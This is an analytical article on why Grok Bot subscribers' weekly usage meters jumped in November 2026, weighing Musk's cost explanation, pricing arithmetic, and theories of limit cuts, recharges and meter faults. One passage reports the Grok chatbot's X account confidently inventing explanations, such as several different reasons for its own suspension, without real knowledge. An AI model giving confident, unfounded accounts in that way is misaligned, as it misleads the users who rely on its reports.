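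Musk said in his reply that Grok Bot cost too much to run, and this influenced later reports. The reply had been viewed about 5.8 million times by 2 November. Subscribers who read it and then saw 80% in the app had a ready explanation for a number they might not have mentioned a week earlier. @DogecoinNorway posted before the reply, so it could not have influenced that post. For most of the other reports, the order is unknown.

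The reports contain little information about which plans were involved. TechSpot couldn't tell whether the problem was confined to the cheapest plan or affected all of them, and the Indian news site Moneycontrol, as relayed by 송, reported that xAI had not confirmed any adjustment by tier. Neighbors was paying $200 a month, while Musk asked another complainer whether upgrading would be too expensive, which suggests a cheaper plan. These two complaints don't show that xAI treated the plans alike, and nobody has published readings from a group of subscribers chosen regardless of whether they had complained.

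## What Musk and xAI said, and the cost explanation

Most of the company's account comes from two short replies that Musk posted on X on 1 November. Neither included a figure for costs, revenue or the weekly allowance. Two statements later in the month, a promise to make Grok Bot use tokens more efficiently and a notice that usage data was slow to load, did not explain what had happened over the weekend.

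### Two replies on 1 November

In one post, @DogecoinNorway asked Musk whether a reset was possible and what had happened to an allowance that normally lasted the week. Musk answered 23 minutes later, at 20:34 UTC: "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue."

Musk could have been answering either question with that sentence. He may have been giving a reason to refuse the reset, since it would give the subscriber more computing for free. Or he may have been explaining what had happened, which would imply that the company had already done something about the cost.

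The past tense favours the second reading. If Musk were refusing to give away more of an expensive service, he would more naturally write that the cost *is* too high. David Gerard, who writes the blog Pivot to AI, also noticed the "was", in a column that Ghedin (2026) republished in Portuguese as *Elon Musk admite que o Grok Bot custa caro demais para operar*. Gerard jokingly suggested that Musk had grown tired of the toy. Still, people type quickly on X, and one verb is weak evidence. Even if Musk did mean that the company had acted, it could have reduced the allowance or started deducting more of it for the same work.

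Musk didn't say whether the user would get the reset. Moneycontrol, as relayed by 송, noted that he promised subscribers no extra usage either.

About an hour later, Musk replied to another complaint by asking whether the extra cost of a more generous plan was too much. He posted this second reply at 21:37 UTC, according to the time encoded in its X post number. A paid upgrade was the only remedy he offered that evening.

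How much upgrading helped depended on the plan. On the October bundle, moving from Premium to Super raised the fee from $30 to $100 a month and the usage allowance by a factor of 3.75. One user estimated that the same work now used three times as much of the allowance. At that rate, a Premium subscriber who moved to Super could do a quarter more work than in October, for $70 more a month. Ultra subscribers had no higher plan to buy.

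Musk was also still advertising Grok Bot. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Ілон Маск обмежує ліміти Grok Bot* (2026) links to a post in which he recommended it for buying family presents. The post's ID number dates it to about 20:24 UTC, after @DogecoinNorway's question and ten minutes before the answer. He evidently didn't want fewer customers, and he described the problem as how much each customer cost compared with what they paid.

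Two other remarks attributed to Musk are harder to use as evidence. The first is a joke that people deserve to have RAM (a computer's working memory) too. According to 송, Basenor reported the joke as Musk's comment on the same issue and took it to mean that the company wanted to spread its computing power more widely. 송 found four other outlets quoting the reply about costs and relied on that instead. The joke doesn't conflict with the reply, but it is a weak basis for a theory about the allowance.

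In the second remark, Musk reportedly called reducing limits and telling users about it a sensible step. The date and original wording are unconfirmed, and small differences in wording could determine whether he was admitting that xAI had reduced limits or giving general advice to companies in its position. If it was advice, xAI doesn't seem to have followed it, since subscribers complained that nobody had told them.

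### How the press read the first reply

TechRadar took the reply as confirmation of a deliberate limit, telling readers whose usage had run out quickly that Musk had "intentionally limited users' AI agent allowances" because of the cost. TechSpot also put "usage cuts" in its headline but couldn't say which plans they applied to.

IBTimes UK reported that Musk had cited costs without clarifying whether the problem involved limits, accounting or display errors. Osmonbekov treated Musk's reply as evidence about the economics of AI agents but didn't claim that SpaceX had reduced the allowance. SpaceX did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

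Unlike TechRadar, a third group of articles reported that Musk had ruled out a fault. In *Musk bremst Grok Bot*, on the German site SmartHome Kompass, Schock (2026) wrote that Musk had confirmed that the jumps were not an error. InternetUA reported the same. These aren't independent confirmations, because Schock credits TechCrunch and the Ukrainian text appears to be a translation of the same TechCrunch article.

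The order of the posts also counts against this reading. InternetUA links to posts by two X users as examples of meters that had risen from 50% to 100% overnight. Their ID numbers date the posts to 22:59 UTC on 1 November and 02:37 UTC the next morning. Musk wrote his reply about two and a half hours before the first and six hours before the second. He may have seen similar complaints earlier, but he was answering a post by @DogecoinNorway about an allowance that had run out four days early. @DogecoinNorway didn't say that the meter had jumped while the agent was idle or ask whether there was a bug.

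So the inference that the company had changed something on purpose is reasonable, though TechRadar may have been wrong to present it as a statement. Nothing Musk wrote supports the claim that he denied a fault. High costs would explain why a company wanted subscribers to use less, but not why a meter would switch back and forth between 77% and 100% while the user was working, as described in a Cursor forum post that Gerard quoted.

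### Promises, and a post of uncertain origin

On 8 November, subscribers were promised fixes that would bring "improved token efficiency and smarter behavior", and were then promised a dramatic improvement by the next day.

"Smarter behavior" could mean that a Bot takes fewer mistaken steps on a website, or that it doesn't start a second Bot when one can do the job. Either would make a job cheaper for SpaceX.

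Musk had made a similar promise on 31 August, when he said automatic token optimization was coming "soon". Basenor pointed out at the time that this was an announcement rather than a release. By the time of the new promise ten weeks later, either the feature had not arrived or it had not solved the problem. The new promise had a one-day deadline, so a subscriber could check it by running the same routine on 7 and 10 November and comparing how far each run moved the usage meter. But without a published figure for a typical job before and after, the company could call almost any saving "dramatic".

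If xAI could make the agent dramatically more efficient in a day, as promised, much of its spending on the agent had been going to waste in its own software. Subscribers had been paying for that waste too, because wasted tokens use up the allowance just as useful ones do. For comparison, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Muse, Meta's agent, was costly to run and that Meta expected to improve its computing efficiency tenfold over the next year, according to Osmonbekov.

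xAI had dealt with a similar problem more openly in the spring. It launched Grok Build, its coding agent, as a beta on 14 May, and users soon complained that they were reaching their limits too quickly. Basenor's *xAI Resets Grok Build Beta Usage Limits After Caching Fix* (2026) describes what the company did twelve days after the launch. It named the cause, which was inefficient caching, said it had made improvements, and reset the limits on every account. When caching works badly, the model processes the same text again at full price. In the first days of November, Grok Bot's subscribers got neither a named cause nor a general reset.

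The most important open lead is a post by Grok's own account on X. It reportedly described changes to allocations and a separate dashboard issue that had since been resolved. The post's date, exact wording and author are unconfirmed. If the company wrote it, it would be the only official statement that a deliberate change and a display problem happened at the same time, and it would fit the mixture of complaints better than Musk's sentence does.

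The explanation's reliability depends mostly on who wrote it. The chatbot usually writes the account's posts, answering automatically when an X user tags it. If asked why a meter had jumped, it might well combine complaints and press reports on X into a confident explanation without any access to xAI's billing records. It did something similar in August 2025, when it gave several different reasons after X briefly suspended the account. Musk wrote that Grok didn't actually know why. People at xAI have also used the account, for instance to apologise in July 2025 for the chatbot's offensive posts, so a company statement there is possible.

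Staff probably wrote the post if it stood on its own, gave times for the dashboard issue and matched a notice elsewhere. The chatbot probably wrote it if it was a reply to a user who had tagged the account, especially if it repeated phrases from that user's question. Until someone produces the original, the post is no stronger evidence than an anonymous comment.

xAI confirmed a later problem with usage data. In a status notice on 10 November, copied in outages.live's *Usage data slow or unavailable for some users* (2026), the company said it was investigating an issue in which the dashboard and the usage APIs, which let other software request the same data, "may be slow or show no usage for some users". The notice listed grok.com as the affected service and 18:32 UTC as the start time.

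The connection between this notice and the jumps is weak. The notice appeared nine days after the weekend and was about missing or late figures, which would make a meter read too low. A late figure can cause an apparent jump when it arrives, though that jump would reflect real work from earlier in the day. The notice also named only grok.com, while many older subscribers saw their Grok Bot usage through a Cursor account. Faults were common anyway. Outages.live counted 56 xAI incidents over the previous 90 days, with a median length of 50 minutes. One of them, about four days earlier, had degraded Grok Bot for an hour and 17 minutes.

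By late November, subscribers had the new chart of usage by Bot or source, but xAI's pricing page still didn't list the size of the allowance.

### Whether the cost explanation adds up

Musk's claim was about a ratio, so it helps to write the ratio out:

**serving cost ÷ revenue = (work per subscriber × cost per unit of work) ÷ fee per subscriber**

The number of subscribers is missing because it cancels out of the ratio of cost to revenue. If each subscriber costs $40 a month to serve and pays $30, growing from 400,000 to 800,000 subscribers doubles both cost and revenue. Growth increases the total loss, but doesn't by itself increase the loss per dollar of revenue.

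Most articles cited Grok Bot's growth alongside Musk's reply. On SpaceX's earnings call on 20 October, Shotwell said it had 800,000 paid weekly users, and Musk said it was "seeing the fastest growth of a product that I've ever seen". Gerard attributed the growth to the company subsidising everyone's tokens to attract users. That is plausible and would explain both the growth and the cost, but neither Musk nor Shotwell described the prices that way.

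On the same call, Musk said that subscribers were using Grok Bot more each week, a remark that is more relevant to the cost. Under a flat monthly fee, heavier use raises cost but not revenue. If the average subscriber does 50% more work and nothing else changes, cost relative to revenue rises by 50%. Musk presented the heavier use, one likely cause of the cost, to investors as good news twelve days before he called the cost unsustainable.

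Average revenue per user may also have fallen. At launch only the most expensive plans included Grok Bot, but by late October a Cursor plan at about $20 a month did too. Unless the newer customers mostly chose expensive plans, the average fell as the user base grew. Shotwell said businesses were the fastest-growing category, using the agent for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. Businesses may pay more per seat, but they also have more work for the agent to do.

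SpaceX has published neither the cost of serving Grok Bot nor its revenue, so nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio. Even the revenue is hard to define, because the $30 SuperGrok fee also covers chat and image generation, and some subscribers were paying it before Grok Bot existed. Counting the whole fee as Grok Bot revenue makes the product look healthier than counting only the money from people who subscribed because of the agent. A "paid weekly user" is also not quite the same as a subscriber. Someone who pays every month but never opens the agent brings in revenue at no serving cost, and presumably isn't among the 800,000.

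The company's statements in November touched on at least two ways to improve the ratio. They included a question about a more generous plan, which would raise the fee, and mentioned token efficiency, which would lower the cost per unit of work. A third way is a smaller allowance, which would reduce the work per subscriber. Most subscribers believed the company had already done this.

A smaller allowance would save money mainly on heavy users. Suppose two subscribers each have a weekly allowance worth $200, and one uses $20 of it while the other uses it all. If the company halves the allowance, the light user notices nothing and the heavy user stops at $100. Their total usage falls from $220 to $120, a 45% saving. If the heavy user had turned on paid On-Demand and kept working, the company would also charge for work that the subscription used to cover.

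### What a subscription buys at list prices

xAI's prices for outside developers, $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, give a rough idea of the amounts involved. Take a single turn in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000. That is a fairly long chat and a fairly short answer.

- Reading costs 100,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.20.
- Writing costs 2,000 × $6 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.012.
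- The turn costs about $0.21 in total.

A $200 monthly fee comes to about $46 a week, which pays for 217 such turns. Caching makes a large difference. If the system has 90,000 of the 100,000 input tokens in its cache and charges $0.50 per million for them, the turn costs about $0.077. The table shows how many turns the fee for each bundle plan would buy in a week:

| Monthly fee | Fee per week | Turns without caching | Turns with 90% of input cached |
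|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $6.90 | 33 | 90 |
| $100 | $23 | 108 | 299 |
| $200 | $46 | 217 | 597 |

Most people would find 217 long exchanges a week enough for a chatbot, but an agent uses them up quickly because a turn here means one call to the model, and a job can need many calls. At 20 calls per job, the $200 fee covers about 11 jobs a week without caching and 30 with it. A routine that runs every 15 minutes and makes one call each time needs 672 calls a week, which is more than the $200 fee covers even with caching. If Grok Bot uses the fast version of the model, which costs developers twice as much, all the numbers in the table fall by half.

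Caching faults are expensive because, in this example, the same turn costs 2.75 times as much without the cache.

List prices normally include a margin for the seller, so SpaceX's own cost per turn is probably lower, perhaps by a lot. The work that Grok Bot sends to Claude Opus 5 is an exception. SpaceX presumably pays Anthropic for those tokens at whatever price the two companies have agreed, and making its own computers more efficient wouldn't reduce that bill.

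Subscribers were apparently getting much more usage than the table shows their fees would buy. The Cursor Pro subscriber whose dashboard implied a weekly allowance of about $200 paid about $20 a month, or $4.60 a week. At list prices without caching, the allowance would cover about 943 of these turns and the fee about 22. If that subscriber used the whole allowance every week, SpaceX would lose money unless its real cost was below 2.3% of the dashboard's prices. If the subscriber used a tenth of it, the company would break even with a real cost of 23% of those prices, which is much more plausible.

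This is the best numerical support for Musk's explanation, even though it rests on an estimate from one account. The explanation depends on how much of their allowance subscribers use. A generous allowance is affordable as long as most people leave most of it unused, but it becomes unaffordable when they start using it heavily every day. An agent that works while its owner sleeps makes such heavy use very easy.

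Other AI companies sell subscriptions on similar terms. TechSpot cites a June analysis which found that a fully used $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription could cover work that would cost $14,000 at OpenAI's developer prices. That is 70 times the fee, compared with about 43 times for the Cursor Pro account. Because a gap of this size wasn't unique to Grok Bot, it doesn't by itself explain why xAI would have acted at the end of October.

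Most of the changes other companies made that week moved towards charging for usage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on 28 October that its business was expanding from per-seat subscriptions to consumption-based charges, according to 송. Under OpenAI's token-based limits, customers who run out will have to wait for a reset, upgrade or buy credits. But Anthropic loosened its limits when it dropped the five-hour cap, so industry-wide cost pressure didn't force every company to tighten limits that week.

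### What else the computers could earn

SpaceX's accounts seem at first to contradict Musk's claim that the product is unsustainable, because they show a profit in its AI division. The division, which SpaceX calls Super Intelligence, took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $431 million after a loss of $1.7 billion, Osmonbekov reported.

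But Grok Bot is too small to affect those figures much. If all 800,000 weekly users paid $30 a month, they would bring in $72 million a quarter, or about 1% of the division's revenue. At $200 a month, they would bring in $480 million, or about 6%. Both amounts are too high for the third quarter, because the agent launched on 11 August, halfway through the quarter, and had half as many users in September. Much of the division's growth came from renting data centres to Anthropic and Google, and that income could have kept the division in profit even if Grok Bot lost money on every subscriber.

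The division's spending on new equipment doesn't confirm or rule out the cost explanation either. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the quarter, more than twice what the division earned. That equipment will run for years and serve many customers, so only a small part of the sum belongs in the cost of serving Grok Bot this autumn.

The rental business may matter more to Musk's complaint than the profit figure. A computer running someone's Bot can't earn rent from Anthropic at the same time. Musk told analysts that smaller companies and hyperscalers (the largest data centre operators) hounded his company "relentlessly" for computing power, and that customers were renewing their contracts at higher prices. He also said it was "not impossible" that new computing equipment would pay for itself within six months next year. At that rate, $1 million of equipment would bring in about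 $2 million a year after running costs.

SpaceX could measure the cost of serving Grok Bot in two ways. The narrow measure covers electricity, staff, wear on the equipment and any payments for other companies' models. The broad measure adds the rent SpaceX gives up by not leasing the computers to other companies. Musk didn't say which he meant. On the broad measure, Grok Bot could become more expensive to serve if other companies offered more for the computers, even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

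Musk said on the call that SpaceX aimed to split its computing power equally between its own products and outside customers. He added that demand for Grok could change this, and that Grok Bot might end up using most of the division's computing power. Twelve days later, he told a subscriber that the product cost too much to serve. The two statements are compatible if he expects the agent to become cheaper to run or its users to pay more. However, a subscriber on a $30 plan is competing with Anthropic and Google for the same machines.

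## Which explanation fits the reports

A company can spend less on its subscribers by shrinking the weekly allowance (a limit cut) or by making the same work use up more of it (an accounting change). A faulty meter, or Bots working unnoticed, could lead to similar complaints without either change. A limit cut is the simplest explanation for the jumps that happened while accounts were idle, provided it removed about half of the allowance or more. It doesn't explain why some meters later fell back, and one kind of accounting change would look exactly the same to a subscriber.

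### A smaller allowance

Cutting the weekly allowance immediately raises the percentage used, even if no Bot is running. The percentage stays up until the next reset, and in later weeks the same work uses a larger share of the allowance.

Suppose an idle meter goes from *p*% to 100%. The subscriber had used *p*% of the old allowance, so the new allowance can't be larger than that:

**smallest possible cut = 100% − *p*%**

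The real cut may have been larger, because the display stops at 100%. The table applies this to the starting points subscribers reported. It also shows how an idle meter would change if the company halved the allowance, or if it counted the week's past work again at three times the old rate.

| Reading before | Smallest cut that gives 100% | After a halved allowance | After a threefold recharge |
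|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 150%, shown as 100% |
| 56% | 44% | 112%, shown as 100% | 168%, shown as 100% |

A halving of the usage limit best fits the reported jumps from 50% to 100%. InternetUA and the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, in *Grok Bot暗暗砍额度，马斯克承认* (2026), describe such jumps on accounts whose owners said they hadn't used the agent, but both relay the same TechCrunch article. People also say "50%" when they mean "about half", and a halving would have moved a meter at 46% only to 92%.

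Halving the weekly limit would also take usage from 56% to 100%, whether or not a Bot was working during that hour, but it would take 30% only to 60%. If the same cut applied to everyone and caused all these jumps by itself, it must have been at least 70%. One second-hand report is weak evidence for a cut that large, and xAI may have cut some plans more than others.

Halving the allowance is also not quite enough to explain @DogecoinNorway's case. Someone who normally stays within the weekly allowance and spreads their use evenly would have used at most 43% of it after three days, or 86% if it were halved. Reaching 100% would take a cut of at least 57% or heavier use than usual that week.

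Cursor has changed an allowance partway through a billing period before. In the summer of 2026 it doubled the included usage for its own coding models, and staff confirmed in the forum thread *Now Available 2x Included Usage* that the increase in the limit was permanent. In another thread, *Clarification needed*, a subscriber wrote that "my total usage halved" that morning. That meter tracked coding work rather than Grok Bot, but the change was the opposite of the November jump.

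Plan downgrades could also explain a few of the jumps. When someone downgrades a linked SuperGrok plan, Cursor can take up to 24 hours to apply the smaller allowance, so a downgrade on Friday might not affect the meter until Saturday morning. Downgrades are unlikely to explain a wave of jumps, since most people wouldn't have downgraded on the same day.

The company could settle the question by publishing each plan's allowance before and after the weekend. Otherwise, the most useful evidence would be a meter that rose while the account was idle but stopped short of 100%. A rise from 20% to 40% would mean that the allowance had halved or the recorded usage had doubled, while a rise to 100% gives only the minimum size of the change. The jumps reported in the press all ended at 100%.

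### A higher charge for the same work

If the company raised the charge only for new work, a subscriber who went to bed at 30% and ran nothing overnight would still wake up to 30%, however large the increase. This explanation therefore can't account for a jump on a truly idle account. It does fit the complaints from people who were using the agent, such as the user in TechSpot's article who estimated that Grok Bot had become three times as expensive.

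The company could also have recharged the work that subscribers had already done that week, at *k* times the old rate. An idle meter would then jump, and the reading would be the same as after a limit cut:

**(*k* × usage) ÷ allowance = usage ÷ (allowance ÷ *k*)**

The left side is the recharge, and the right side is an allowance divided by *k*. A twofold recharge and a halved allowance both take 50% to 100%, so the percentage alone can't distinguish them. A threefold recharge, like the loss of two-thirds of the allowance, would take 30% to 90% and would reach 100% only from 33.3% or higher. The largest reported jump started from "about 30%", which is close to the threefold estimate. The two claims come from different people, though, and the match may be a coincidence.

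A deliberate recharge of past usage seems less likely than a cut to the limits. The company would have to revise charges for work it had already recorded, when it could get the same result by lowering one number per plan. But a recharge could happen by accident if the meter recalculated the whole week from token counts and the latest prices each time someone opened it. Neither company has said how the meter calculates usage.

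New work can also become more expensive even if list prices stay the same. In *Grok 4.5 pricing for subscription plans*, a Cursor staff member explained that each model uses up the pool for Cursor's own models at its own token rate, so the same amount of work can drain the pool faster on one model than on another. If Grok Bot had moved jobs from the standard version of Grok 4.7 to the fast one, their cost at list prices would have doubled.

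Poor caching, which Basenor reported as the cause of Grok Build's trouble in May, could do the same. It makes a typical turn 2.75 times as expensive at list prices, which is close to the threefold estimate. The options for 720p and ten-second clips added to Grok's video tool in February also greatly increased the tokens used per request, according to Basenor's account as relayed by 송. A subscriber who chose them would run out sooner even if the allowance stayed the same.

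The size of the increase needed to explain the report also depends on when it began. If new work started using more of the allowance at the beginning of @DogecoinNorway's week, about 2.3 times the usual rate would be enough to use it up in three days. If the change came after two ordinary days, the user would have had to use the remaining 71% or so in one day, which is five times the usual rate. The user also wrote that many people had been running out quickly that week. If so, something had probably changed before Saturday night.

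An export of usage from before and after the weekend could identify an accounting change if it listed the tokens and charges for each job. If the accounting changed, the charge per token would have gone up. A cut to the limit would have left that charge the same, but each dollar charged would use a larger percentage of the weekly limit.

### A fault in the meter

The week's recorded usage should only rise between resets. A smaller allowance, a higher charge and unnoticed work all raise the percentage, so the best sign of a fault is a percentage that falls without a reset, an upgrade, a refund or a restored allowance.

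IBTimes UK mentioned allowances that fluctuated overnight but gave no readings. The Cursor forum post is more useful because it describes a meter switching between 77% and 100%. A reset would have taken the meter to zero, not 77%, and an upgrade would have lowered it once without making it switch back and forth.

Different parts of the system may have had different allowances for the same account. If usage stood at 77% of the old allowance, a cut of 23% or more would make it show as 100%. During a gradual rollout, some servers might have had the new allowance while others still had the old one, so the reading would have depended on which server answered. A mix-up between plans could also make the percentage jump and then fall back, if someone had both a Cursor plan and a linked subscription and Grok Bot sometimes used the smaller allowance.

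Both ideas are guesses, but a subscriber could test them with a series of timed screenshots. If the system was switching between two allowances, the lower reading would rise as the subscriber did more work, while the higher one stayed at 100%.

A fault could also make the meter jump once and stay there. If the system recorded a week's charges twice, an idle meter would go from 50% to 100%, as it would if the allowance were halved. Late charges for work the Bot finished before its owner went to bed could also cause an overnight jump. An exact doubling is therefore weak evidence that someone halved the allowance on purpose.

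Whether Grok Bot kept working at 100% could help distinguish a display error from a wrong balance. On the older plans, it should stop when the allowance runs out if the subscriber has no credits and has turned off On-Demand. If it kept working for such a subscriber, the displayed percentage was probably wrong, but if it stopped, the system was treating the allowance as used up, correctly or not.

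*Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* describes an unexplained loss of credits, which makes a charging fault in November believable. However, that case involved credits rather than the weekly usage percentage.

Derek Neighbors later found that a $200 plan ran out in 14 hours. A fault could explain this only if it lasted or came back. The clearest confirmation of a fault would be an incident report from the company with the times, the accounts affected and any corrections to their usage.

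### Work the subscriber didn't notice

Overnight background work would look like one large jump to a subscriber who checked the meter only before bed and after breakfast.

An overnight jump to 100% would take a large but possible amount of work. On the Cursor Pro account whose dashboard implied a weekly allowance of about $200, going from 50% to 100% takes about $100 of usage. At list prices, a fairly long call costs between $0.08 and $0.21, depending on caching, so $100 pays for roughly 470 to 1,300 calls. A routine that runs every five minutes would run 108 times in nine hours, so it would need between four and 12 calls per run. That is quite possible if each run has to open a website and read a few pages.

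But a routine like that would have used just as much of the allowance on earlier nights. If it used half the allowance every night, the subscriber would have run out in two nights and would have had this problem for weeks. Only new work could explain a sudden jump. The subscriber might have just set up a routine, or a long job might have got stuck and kept retrying. Some routines may also run only on the first of the month, which could explain a few of the jumps on 1 November.

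The timing of the reports also makes forgotten routines a less likely explanation. With about 800,000 paid weekly users, a few people probably have a runaway Bot every weekend, but forgotten routines on unrelated accounts wouldn't normally cause a wave of complaints at the same time. An update that made every Bot busier could cause such a wave, but then the cause would be the company's software rather than subscribers' forgetfulness.

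The rise from 56% to 100% in one hour requires much more intensive work. On the same Pro account, 44 points would be worth $88, and using that much would take about seven to 19 calls a minute for the whole hour. Several Bots working at once might make that many calls.

On Cursor Ultra, using 44 points would take even more, roughly 370 million tokens, based on the 8.4 million or so per point in olegdater's September export in *Grok Bot Ultra users*. That is more than olegdater used in two whole days. If the user in TechSpot's article had Ultra, a limit cut or a fault is a more likely explanation than an hour of work.

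A list of runs with start and end times would show whether a Bot had been working. The company evidently has such data, since support could tell olegdater how much of the usage came from automations. For someone on the October bundle, the list would also have to include Cursor and the Grok apps.

### Seven days down to 14 hours

Halving the allowance would not by itself explain Neighbors's twelvefold difference. At the same pace of work, an allowance that used to last a full week would last 84 hours if halved and 56 hours if cut to a third.

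To get down to 14 hours, xAI would have had to cut the allowance by about 92%. A cut that large would have moved a meter from 10% to 100% even if the subscriber wasn't using the agent at the time. If xAI had made this cut on every plan, almost anyone who had used the agent that week would have hit the limit at once. It would also be odd for another user to describe such a cut as a halving.

Differences in workload could easily make up the rest, because these factors multiply. If the allowance halved, the Bot switched to a model that costs twice as much, and its chats became long enough to triple the cost of each turn, the allowance would run out 12 times as fast. The subscriber who started *Clarification needed* used the same method to calculate that Cursor's summer offers gave four times as much work, because they doubled the included usage and halved the usual rate.

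Olegdater's log may be a better baseline than Neighbors's own earlier week. In September, olegdater used 65% of a $200 plan's allowance on the first day, a pace that would use it up in about 37 hours. Shortening that to 14 hours would take a cut of about 62% in the allowance, a factor of about 2.6, which is much closer to what other subscribers estimated.

This compares two people who may have been doing very different work, and olegdater's first day may not have been a full 24 hours. Neighbors described the load as moderate, but that may not rule out such a fast pace, since olegdater also considered the September usage moderate.

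### Several causes at once

A shortage of money would give the company a reason to limit usage, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct. High costs fit the smaller allowances that TechRadar inferred from Musk's reply, but a higher charge per job would also have saved money by making subscribers stop sooner. A faulty meter could also have caused the jumps, even if the company was worried about costs.

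xAI also didn't need the overnight jumps to save money. It could have introduced a smaller allowance at each subscriber's next reset. That would have delayed the savings by a week at most, and no idle meter would have moved. Charging more for past work wouldn't have recovered anything either, since SpaceX had already paid to do it. If the company did cut the limit, the jumps were probably a side effect of applying the new allowance to a week that had already started, as Cursor does after a downgrade.

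The rise from about 30% to 100% is the hardest report to explain, but a smaller allowance and a long overnight job could together have caused it. If the allowance was halved, the meter would have gone from 30% to 60%. A Bot job that would have used 20% of the old allowance would then have used 40% of the new one, bringing the meter to 100%. The subscriber might reasonably conclude that the company had cut the limit by 70%.

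If one server still had the old allowance, the same account would sometimes show 50% instead of 100%. A limit cut, unnoticed work and a display fault would then all have contributed to the same complaint. The subscriber could be right that the meter was broken even if the company had changed the allowance on purpose.

### Records from before and after the weekend

Two accounts from before November give usable baselines. The Cursor Pro subscriber's figures in *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?* come to about $2 per point, and olegdater's Ultra export gives tokens per point. The table shows what someone on the same plan should have found in November if the allowance had halved, or if new work had become three times as expensive. Its figures assume a similar mix of tokens and a dashboard that shows the higher charges.

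| Measure | Before the weekend | With a halved allowance | With a threefold charge for new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per point, Cursor Pro | $2.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Tokens per point, Cursor Ultra | 8.4 million | 4.2 million | 2.8 million |

The dollar figure is the better test of a limit cut because it depends less on which model the Bot used or how well caching worked. No matching figures from November have surfaced. Neighbors compared two periods on a $200 plan, but reported only hours, not tokens or charges.

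Cursor's help page on plans and billing doesn't give the sizes of the usage limits. The copy from 3 November has no new rule for counting usage on the older plans. The only visible change to those plans' meter since the copy from 25 October is its name in the phone app, which went from "Weekly usage" to "Weekly usage limit".

The lack of a notice on that page is weak evidence against a cut. On 25 October the page still didn't mention the bundle that SpaceXSI had announced 13 days earlier, so a change to the allowance made over the weekend could easily be missing too.
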